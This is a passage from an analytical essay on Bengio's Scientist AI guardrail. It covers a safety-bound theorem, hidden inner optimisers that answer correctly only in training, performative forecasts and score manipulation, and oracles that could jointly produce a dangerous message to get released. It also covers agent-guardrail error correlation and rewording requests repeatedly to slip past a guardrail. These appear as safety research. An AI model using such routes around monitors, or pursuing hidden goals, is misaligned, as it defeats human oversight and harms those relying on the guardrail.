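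*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 design, makes the related criticism that the Predictor would be hard to train without human data, but that training on human data leads back to an AI that can play a malicious character. Marking claims is the obvious reply, though there is still no finished algorithm for it. Wiblin suggested that existing language models could do the marking, and Bengio said that was the plan.

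Bengio also said that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts wouldn't make much difference. This is plausible if the errors are scattered. But if the labelling model consistently recorded AI companies' safety claims as measurements, the Predictor would underestimate the risk from all those companies' agents, even if the mislabelled records were a tiny part of the data.

### The safety bound

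Even with perfect marking and a perfect objective, the deployed network will be imperfect. The theorem is about how likely its imperfections are to be dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues start with a harm that the designers specify. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm over the whole deployment by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never releases any output.

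A Predictor's loss is a number that measures how far it is from the posterior. The loss is zero only if the two agree on every question. A loss band is the set of all Predictors whose loss falls in a narrow range, such as 0.30 to 0.31. Predictors in the same band are about equally wrong overall, but they can be wrong about different things. One might misjudge football results, and another whether payments are harmful.

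Now imagine generating a vast number of networks at random, before any training, and sorting them into bands. Some fraction of each band is dangerous. The largest such fraction is $R_{\text{shell}}$. Training won't choose evenly among the Predictors in a band, so the dangerous fraction may be higher among trained Predictors than among random ones. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times higher it can be, in any band and at any point in training. The theorem is:

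$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \ \leq\ C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Suppose training leads to one band 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time. In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is a weighted average of the two fractions, so it is also at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$.

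For example, suppose that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. But if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

The theorem assumes that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists but doesn't specify its size. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice, but they give reasons to think that both are small.

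### Why twenty misses are rarer than one

We expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm often takes many mistakes that fit together. To empty the company's account through twenty payments, the agent needs the guardrail to miss all twenty. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would miss any given payment, and the misses are independent, the fraction that would miss all twenty is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

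Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each. With the same 1% and assumption of independence, the fraction is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared this to winning a game of Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, the chance of winning is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

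These tiny numbers are only valid if the misses are independent. Suppose that one Predictor in 1,000 has learned the false rule that a payment is safe if a senior manager has approved it, and that the agent has obtained such an approval for all twenty payments. That single error causes all twenty misses, so at least 0.001 of the band misses everything, which is 10³⁷ times the earlier figure. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the bound is back to 1.

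Shared causes like this seem likely in a neural network, because the same weights produce all of its answers. Bengio and colleagues say that their 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction of dangerous Predictors, including any that are dangerous because of one bad rule. So the theorem still holds if errors have shared causes, but then there's much less reason to think $R_{\text{shell}}$ is astronomically small.

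An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. It treats each question as a separate dimension and a Predictor's errors as a vector. With a million questions, twenty of them critical, a vector in a random direction has on average only 0.002% of its squared length in the critical dimensions. If a Predictor must have at least 1% there to be dangerous, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of dangerous vectors below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰.

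Real networks' errors won't point in random directions, so the general version of the bound has four terms for each band:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{band}) \ \leq\ \exp\left[K + K^{\mu} + \log N - d\Psi\right]$$

Here $d\Psi$ measures how rare the dangerous patterns are, and it is about 26,000 in the arrow example. $N$ is the number of patterns of misses that would lead to the harm. $K^{\mu}$ measures how much the random starting networks are already biased towards those patterns, and $K$ measures how much training adds to that bias. Suppose the other three terms in the exponent sum to 40. If $d\Psi$ is 100, the bound is $e^{-60}$, or about 10⁻²⁶. If shared causes reduce $d\Psi$ to 30, the exponent is +10 and the bound is useless. Bengio and colleagues warn that $d\Psi$ can collapse in this way if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

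Bengio and colleagues also limit the argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones, but a forged invoice for $40,000 needs only one approval. If giving that approval is enough to make a Predictor dangerous, and 1% of the Predictors in some band would give it, then $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least 0.01. Since $C_{\text{bad}}$ can't be less than 1, the bound is at least 1%. A capable agent might also look for plans that need as few approvals as possible.

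### What training does to the odds

The comparison with Go also shows why rarity isn't enough. A random network has practically no chance of playing Go well, but training on wins reliably produces networks that do. Training can find behavior that it rewards, however rare that behavior is. In the theorem's terms, a tiny $R_{\text{shell}}$ doesn't help if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is enormous.

This is why consequence-invariant training is important to the argument. In Go, each win is a signal that training is getting closer to a strong player. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor's training has no comparable signal for getting closer to a harmful plan. If training does favour dangerous Predictors within a band, the cause must be an accidental correlation between danger and something training responds to.

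They propose looking for such accidents by taking Predictors with nearly equal loss, defining a stand-in for the dangerous group, and checking whether features such as the gradients (which training uses to adjust the network) reveal which Predictors belong to it. If so, $K$ may be large.

Bengio was more confident in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026. He said that the probability of the system achieving a difficult, harmful goal of its own would be astronomically small, and that adding noise during training would help secure this guarantee. In the July paper, he and his colleagues wrote that the effect of noise on $C_{\text{bad}}$ still needs theoretical and empirical study.

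The argument also depends on training starting from a randomly initialized network. Bengio said in the interview that the guarantees disappear if developers adapt an existing language model instead of training from scratch. The theorem helps explain why, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the fraction of starting networks that are dangerous, and a model that has already learned to imitate people may start with some of the drives the design is supposed to avoid. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper, so the first guardrails may well be built this way, and the theorem does not support the safety of such guardrails.

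The paper also includes a simpler result that doesn't use $C_{\text{bad}}$, for readers who doubt that it is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This requires the exact posterior to be safe over a whole deployment, which the designers have to check or assume. The result also doesn't show how safe the Predictor is at any point before that limit.

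### A hidden optimiser inside the network

AI safety researchers particularly worry about an accidental correlation between predicting well and having goals. A network might become good at prediction by developing an inner optimiser, which is an internal process that plans and pursues a goal. Predicting what people and AI agents will do requires some understanding of planning, so networks that can plan may have a lower loss. If these networks are also more likely to have goals of their own, training could favour dangerous Predictors even though nobody rewarded them for being dangerous.

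Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser could do harm in only two ways. Its planning could appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it. Otherwise, it would have to give a consistent pattern of wrong answers about harm. Such a pattern would raise the loss, and few Predictors with that loss would show it.

The argument about the loss is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that safety questions make up 5% of the weight in training, that there are 50,000 of them, and that the optimiser answers twenty wrongly. Those twenty carry 0.05 × 20/50,000, or 0.002%, of the total weight, so a Predictor could get them all badly wrong and still have a low loss. Although Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to have a minimum weight, each question still has little weight. The reply therefore depends mostly on such a set of errors being rare, but a single inner optimiser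 could cause all twenty at once.

An optimiser that could tell training from deployment, perhaps from a clue like the disturbed activity in the LawZero experiment, might also answer correctly whenever it was in training.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues suggested that a powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world will probably generate some about itself. Mismatches between its model of the world and reality could then produce the equivalent of lasting goals, even without a hidden goal. The 2026 definition of danger covers this case because it counts any pattern of errors that leads to the harm, whatever the cause, but the definition doesn't show that the case is rare.

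### Knowledge that never reaches the answers

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which arises because a network may contain information that never appears in its answers. It might have detected every sign that an invoice is forged and still answer as a typical accountant would, because its training data consist of what people say. If nobody can tell whether a guardrail is answering this way, it might seem honest without being honest.

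In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that he hadn't solved this problem but that a guardrail could do without a full solution. He divides answers into "true", "false" and "unknown". In the worst case, the network answers "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but its confident answers become reliable with enough data and computing power. A guardrail that blocks an action whenever the answer is "unknown" can still work if the network withholds knowledge, as long as the network isn't confidently wrong.

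The claim that the payment will cause harm isn't yet true or false, so Bengio asks instead whether the posterior probability of harm is below 1%. Given the data and the prior, that question has a definite answer, which a computer with enough power could calculate.

The claim that confident answers are reliable is about how often they're wrong. For example, the Predictor would fail if it put the risk below 1% when the posterior put it above 2%. Bengio and colleagues show that if the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions that come up, the proportion of those questions on which it fails this way shrinks towards zero with more training. At any stage of training, some failures may remain for an agent to find.

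The 2026 paper also has a more general reply, which seems stronger. Hidden knowledge matters to the bound only if it changes the answers about harm. If the network has detected the forgery and the Predictor reports a 40% risk, the guardrail blocks the payment anyway. If it reports 0.1%, that departs from the posterior and counts toward the bound like any other error. The theorem therefore doesn't require anyone to read the network's hidden knowledge, but the guarantee again depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$.

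### When the posterior itself is wrong

The theorem compares the Predictor with the posterior rather than with reality, and it uses the posterior even to measure how dangerous a Predictor is. If the data contain no trace of some new kind of fraud, the posterior may give that fraud a very low probability. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would then approve the fraudulent payments, and it would still count as safe under the theorem.

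Somebody could also cause this deliberately. For example, a company that sells an AI agent and trains the guardrail for it could leave all reports of the agent's past failures out of the guardrail's data, and the training could still follow the consequence-invariance rule exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the prior is neutral and that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect. They think selecting data in this way would be hard and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they exclude such attacks from their analysis.

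A related worry is that the posterior might come to favour a theory in which a hidden, malicious agent explains the data. They answer that a posterior that gave this theory significant weight would also predict the harm the agent would do, so the guardrail would become more cautious. That seems right, but it doesn't help if the relevant evidence is missing.

Planted documents are a smaller problem because the marking step records only that somebody wrote them. This protection fails if an attacker can influence the marking step. Records from deployment can also enter the next version's dataset, and an agent might write its reports with that in mind.

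*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the more basic objection that no amount of passive observation can teach the Predictor what causes what, unless it also acts on the world or makes assumptions about causes. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the training data could include what other agents did and what happened next. Such records can teach a system about the effects of actions it has never taken, but they're less useful for a kind of action that nobody has tried, which a guardrail for advanced agents may well have to judge. In that case, the Predictor is likely to make a mistake rather than collude.

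### Testing the two numbers

Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, particularly the bands where training tends to end. Finding many such Predictors would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

Finding no dangerous Predictors would prove much less. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a billion Predictors in a band are dangerous, you would need to draw about three billion at random from that band, test each one reliably, and find none dangerous. Random networks almost never predict well, so hardly any would land in the low-loss bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling these bands with methods from statistical physics. They accept that such tests can refute a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ but can't certify one without further arguments.

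### What the authors leave out

The largest omission for a guardrail is adversarial queries, which are questions designed to produce a wrong answer. The 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of twenty misses applies only if the agent makes each request once. Suppose it can try 500 wordings of each request, and each wording has an independent 1% chance of getting past the guardrail. The chance of getting all twenty payments through is then (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)²⁰, or about 88%. This requires no coordination by the Predictor, because the agent finds the wordings that work. Bengio and colleagues expect their design to resist such attacks to some extent, but leave the details to future work.

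They also leave out deliberate misuse, corrections for limited data and computing power, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. They don't settle which harms the designers should specify, either. They write that a definition of harm that withstood optimisation pressure would arguably solve the whole alignment problem by itself, though their design doesn't need a perfect one. *AI Safety* treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger arrangement, which would also need independent verification and operational controls.

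The theorem also doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and getting a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor only estimates probabilities, so a Scaffold would have to turn them into such a plan. The guardrail would then have to catch the dangerous step. If developers trained the Predictor on the results of its own actions, they would bring back the rewards for consequences that the design tries to remove.

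Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for an agent, but the July paper doesn't contain a proof of this. The agent would share one network with its guardrail, so a single error could make a bad action look both useful and safe.

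## Could accurate predictors still steer events or coordinate with one another?

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance that a local bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm, and the chance of a run is 5%. If the forecast is 50% or more, many rush to withdraw, and the chance is 95%.

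If the newspaper forecasts a 5% chance of a run on the bank, the forecast is accurate, because the chance really is 5% once people have read it. A forecast of 95% is accurate for the same reason. Every other forecast is wrong. For example, publishing 30% leads to a 5% chance of a run, and publishing 70% leads to a 95% chance. Requiring accuracy therefore still leaves two possible forecasts, and the bank's chance of survival depends on which one the newspaper prints.

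A performative prediction is one that changes the chance of the thing it predicts. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies. Having no goals doesn't remove this problem, because something still has to determine which forecast the AI makes, even if it is only an accident of training.

A guardrail's forecasts are performative too. Suppose a payment would have a 30% chance of causing harm if it went ahead, and the guardrail blocks any payment with a forecast risk of 5% or more. A forecast of 5% or more prevents the harm by blocking the payment, while a lower forecast lets the payment through at a 30% risk. No forecast of what will actually happen can be accurate, so the guardrail has to estimate the chance of harm if the payment goes ahead, which is 30% whether or not the guardrail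 blocks it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want warnings that prevent what they predict.

### What a scoring rule rewards

People often judge forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. Squared error is one example. If the forecast is $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the expected squared error is

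$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the chance is 50%. A forecaster who can't influence the event can reduce only the first term, by being honest. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasters have no influence, as a 1956 paper by McCarthy stated explicitly. A forecaster with influence can also reduce the second term, by making the event more predictable.

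In the bank example, the two accurate forecasts tie, with an expected error of 0.0475 each. But if panic makes a run 99% likely instead of 95%, the alarming forecast becomes 99% and its expected error falls to 0.0099. A forecaster that maximises its score will then choose that forecast and cause the run, because a run is easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) notes that the same incentive could favour outcomes in which people die, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

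The forecast with the best score may not even be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank run whose probability depends smoothly on the forecast:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate here. A forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error, even though the chance of a run is then only 94.6%. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it also makes the run more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds.

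Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond one formula. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the resulting probabilities, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, where the largest possible distance is about 1.4.

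Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. For questions with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster, for example, might be paid millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. When several forecasts would be accurate, the rules also favour either the lowest or the highest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022) reports a more optimistic result in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, where a simple class of rules discourages manipulation in a two-outcome model with audits.

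Another approach is to train the system by publishing a forecast, observing how likely the event then becomes, and moving the next forecast towards that probability, without ever rewarding the system for its effect on the event. In the bank example, a system that starts at 30% settles at 5%, while one that starts at 70% settles at 95%. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that such a system could be safer because its choice among accurate forecasts depends on factors such as its starting point and serves no goal. This removes the incentive to cause a run, as consequence-invariant training is also meant to do, but a forecast that settles at 95% still makes a run likely.

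### Two predictors that confirm each other

Now suppose that two banks, A and B, have lent each other a lot of money, and each has its own predictor. Each bank's depositors know that trouble at the other would spread to theirs, so they watch the other bank's forecast. If the predicted chance of a run on B is below 50%, the chance of a run on A is 5%, and otherwise it is 95%. The same holds with the banks swapped.

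If B's predictor forecasts 5%, the accurate forecast for A is also 5%, which makes B's 5% accurate. Two forecasts of 95% make each other accurate in the same way. Someone who tested A's predictor alone, with B's forecast held fixed, would find that it was accurate and had no influence on the event it predicted. This can happen without the predictors exchanging messages or having goals. It isn't collusion, because the pair has no joint strategy and gains nothing, but it can still ruin both banks.

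Predictors that try to maximise their scores could go further. Suppose again that alarm makes a run 99% likely. Both predictors score better if both forecast 99% than if both forecast 5%, but neither improves its score by switching alone. If A's predictor switches to 99% while B's stays at 5%, the chance of a run on A is still 5%, and the expected error of A's predictor jumps to about 0.93. Near-copies could switch together. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor that predicts a similar system will give a similar answer, and so picks a forecast that would be self-fulfilling for both. The near-duplicate players who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma use the same reasoning. It depends on the predictor trying to improve its score, which the Scientist AI is not supposed to do.

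Armstrong and O'Rorke give an example of how much goals matter. Their oracle can only choose from a list of answers short enough to be safe, say five bits long, which allows 32 answers. To get a ten-bit answer, you might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if you can check and reward the first half before you run the second oracle. If you can only judge the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message that gets both of them released. Suppose just one of the 1,024 combinations is dangerous. Two oracles that answered at random would produce it about 0.1% of the time, but two capable oracles with the goal of being released would try to produce it every time.

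### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed the counterfactual oracle, which gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. In the original bank example, a random device would occasionally hide the forecast from everyone. An automated system would then wait to see whether a run happened and score the forecast. The rest of the time, the oracle would shut down with a reward of zero before anyone read its answer. Its reward is

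$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer $o$ is hidden and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer with the actual outcome $F$. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. If the chance of a run without any forecast is 5%, it answers 5%. Frightening the depositors would gain it nothing, because it can only frighten them when there is no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward.

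The disadvantage is that the oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if the forecast was hidden, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if investors and customers could see it. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. For a company that would earn 6 with the forecast hidden, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the actual profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to come true.

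This method would be hard to use for a guardrail. Armstrong and O'Rorke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone actually tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Similarly, a guardrail could learn how harmful suspicious payments are only if the company sometimes made them without seeing its warning. A company might accept that for small invoices, but nobody should accept it for potentially catastrophic actions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning. This avoids real-world experiments, but the answers are then only as good as the model.

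Armstrong and O'Rorke also warn against asking a second counterfactual oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been hidden. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen when people read the second one's answer, instead of what would happen if they read neither.

This could fail for the linked banks. Suppose each bank's forecast is hidden 1% of the time, independently of the other's. In 99% of the episodes that count towards the score of A's predictor, depositors can still read the forecast for B. If that forecast is 95%, the best forecast for A is about 94%, and the same applies with the banks reversed, so each alarming forecast still helps make the other accurate. Hiding both forecasts at the same time would solve this, but only if everyone whose predictor could affect the banks took part.

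Hubinger and colleagues think that even having a predictor assume nobody will read its answer may not be enough, because other AIs might still predict what it would have said, and people might read those predictions. They conclude that you probably have to ask about a world without any powerful AIs. A guardrail can't do that, because it has to judge what powerful AIs are about to do.

### Predicting what another AI would write

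Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about models that predict the output of other AIs. A predictor asked in 1990 to continue the record of an exceptionally strong chess game should have predicted the moves of human players, but by 2022 it should have predicted those of machines. Similarly, a language model asked for a brilliant piece of safety research might treat an AI as the most likely author. If that AI is malign, the model's output will be its best prediction of what a malign AI would write.

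Suppose the model thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malign superintelligence already exists and could fake any document. It also thinks that humans would produce the research you asked for with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Once you tell it that the research exists, the probability that the superintelligence wrote it is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.00001} \approx 99\%$$

A predictor could write part of a malign superintelligence's plan even if that superintelligence doesn't exist, and even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and has no goals of its own. Two predictors with similar training, used by different organisations, might even predict what the same malign author would write and each produce part of its plan. Their outputs would then fit together even though the predictors had never interacted.

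The Scientist AI should be less vulnerable to this, because it estimates whether statements are true, and whether a payment will cause harm doesn't depend on what anyone would write about it. But Bengio and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that you could in principle recover ordinary next-word prediction from the Predictor by asking it suitable questions. A Scaffold that used the Predictor to write text this way would be vulnerable again.

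### Choosing among consistent forecasts

Hubinger and colleagues observe that a model's predictions have never affected its training data, so ordinary training gives it no reason either to consider the effects of its predictions or to ignore them. The 2026 paper tries to address this by requiring the Predictor to treat the release of a forecast as an outside intervention. The Predictor must be able to answer questions such as "If the Scaffold published a forecast of 70%, how likely would a run be?" Its training data could include small artificial cases in which forecasts influence events.

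In the bank example, the Predictor would answer 5% for any published forecast below 50% and 95% for any other. Each of these questions has a single correct answer, so the choice between the two self-fulfilling forecasts no longer happens inside the Predictor. The Scaffold looks for a forecast $q$ that remains correct after publication:

$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \text{the Scaffold publishes } q)$$

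It finds 5% and 95%, and uses its auditable criteria, which are mainly about safety, to choose between them. Here it would publish 5%.

This choice still steers events. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if you can specify which outcomes are desirable and reward predictions that bring them about, you are effectively building an agent. But people can at least inspect the Scaffold's criteria, which helps when one outcome is clearly worse, as with the bank. Inspection helps less when two self-fulfilling election forecasts favour different candidates. No safety rule can settle that choice, so it would probably be better to publish neither.

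Sometimes no consistent forecast exists. Suppose the government will rescue the bank only if the published chance of a run is 50% or more. A rescue cuts the actual chance to 5%, and without one it stays at 95%. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast that comes closest to being consistent, which here is 50%, or 45 percentage points too high. The Scaffold would do better to publish both conditional forecasts, so that officials could see that the bank isn't safe unless the government rescues it.

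Treating forecasts as interventions also doesn't solve the problem of having several predictors. Suppose two companies want to pay the same struggling supplier in advance, and each has a guardrail that blocks payments with at least a 10% chance of loss. The chance that the supplier fails and they lose their money is 5% if both pay, but 95% if only one does. If each guardrail expects the other to allow the payment, both correctly estimate a 5% risk and allow it. If each expects the other to block it, both correctly estimate a 95% risk and block it, and the supplier goes bankrupt. Each guardrail controls only one payment, so neither can choose the better result alone. They would have to coordinate, which someone worried about collusion might have tried to prevent.

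### A second instance as a check

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes another safeguard. Before people see an answer, a second instance of the Scientist AI estimates whether showing it would cause harm or break ethical rules, such as a rule against influencing elections. The second instance can't change the answer, but the system can withhold it.

This would work well in the original bank example. Suppose the system is about to publish a 95% forecast of a run, and the chance of a run without any forecast is 5%. The second instance should find that publishing raises the log-odds of a run by about 5.9, far more than a sensible limit would allow. But the benefit comes from asking a second question, which the first instance could have answered just as well, because two instances of the same network are interchangeable if they have no memory between queries.

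The second instance is therefore not a very independent check. If the network has wrongly learned that depositors ignore newspapers, both instances will make the same mistake. Similarly, if training had accidentally given the network a hidden goal that a bank run would serve, the second instance would share that goal and have a reason to approve the forecast.

Withholding an answer can also influence people. If the newspaper prints a forecast every Monday and leaves it out only when it would be alarming, depositors will soon learn that a missing forecast is a bad sign. If a missing forecast makes a run 90% likely, publishing 95% would raise the log-odds by only about 0.75 compared with publishing nothing, so a limit of 1 would allow it. The Scaffold could avoid this by publishing the other consistent forecast, 5%, but only if its rules require it to look for safer alternatives instead of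 only approving or rejecting the first forecast it gets.

A separately trained network would be a more independent check, since it would make different errors in approximating the posterior. But training is supposed to bring all Predictors with the same data and prior to the same answers, so better training makes them disagree less often. If the shared data contain nothing about how depositors react to forecasts, a second Predictor is unlikely to detect the danger. A checker with other evidence, such as a regulator with private records of what depositors did in earlier bank runs, might detect it.

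## Can a guardrail and an agent fail together without any intent?

An agent and its guardrail can let a harmful payment through because they make the same mistake. Suppose a forger copies a supplier's letterhead, quotes a real order number and writes that the supplier has changed banks. The agent treats the letter as genuine and proposes the payment. The guardrail was trained on documents similar to the agent's, so it also treats the letter as genuine and returns a low probability of harm. The company loses $40,000, just as it would have if the two systems had colluded, although neither intended the loss.

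### How much a shared weakness costs

Imagine giving both systems a large pile of forged invoices. The agent accepts a share $p$ of them as genuine, and the guardrail accepts a share $q$. The share that both accept is

$$P(\text{both}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If $\rho$ is 0, one system's errors tell you nothing about the other's. If $p$ and $q$ are equal and $\rho$ is 1, the two systems accept exactly the same forgeries. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study pairs of language models.

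If each system accepts 5% of the forgeries and their errors are independent, both accept 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both accept about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many.

Testing the guardrail alone wouldn't reveal this, because its error rate is 5% whether or not its errors are correlated with the agent's. In use, though, the guardrail only judges forgeries that the agent has accepted. If the errors are independent, it misses 5% of those. With a correlation of 0.5, it misses 2.625/5, or 52.5%. So a guardrail that catches 95% of forgeries in a test could catch fewer than half of the forgeries that the agent accepts.

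### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it looked only at questions both got wrong, because any two good models will agree on many right answers. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

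In the larger collection, sharing a developer raised the match rate by about seven percentage points, as did sharing a basic architecture. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

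More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement you would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

This correction is important because two models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, so the trend isn't just caused by companies reusing their own models. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and their preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied.

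Better models can make a safer pair even when their errors are more correlated. If two models each have a 10% error rate and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, they are both wrong 3.7% of the time. If two better models each have a 2% error rate and a correlation of 0.6, they are both wrong only 1.2% of the time. But the guardrail in the better pair misses 61% of the agent's errors, compared with 37% in the other pair, so it contributes less to the system's safety.

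A panel of guardrails has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is roughly

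$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

and at this correlation it can never exceed about 2.6, however many judges you add. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Some of the errors Kohli counted may be reasonable readings, since people often disagreed about these sentences too. Exam questions and sentence pairs are also very different from judging whether an agent's action is harmful, and most of these models are much less capable than the best of late 2026. So nobody should treat 0.39 as an estimate for a real agent and its guardrail. But even a correlation of that size would matter. In the invoice example, about 2.1% of the forgeries would get past both systems, eight times as many as if their errors were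 independent.

### Are models lenient towards similar models?

A model that shares another model's mistakes tends to grade it too generously. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and the model it is grading gets 60 right, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 15 questions, the judge gives credit for 55 + 5 = 60 answers, which is the correct total. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, it gives credit for 55 + 9 = 64.

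In the actual data, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. This matters for guardrails because Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because good models tend to resemble good judges, but the relationship persisted for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

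It is less clear whether models also favour their own work, beyond sharing its mistakes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text. It also cites a comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Differences in quality can easily look like favouritism, so studies such as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adjust for them.

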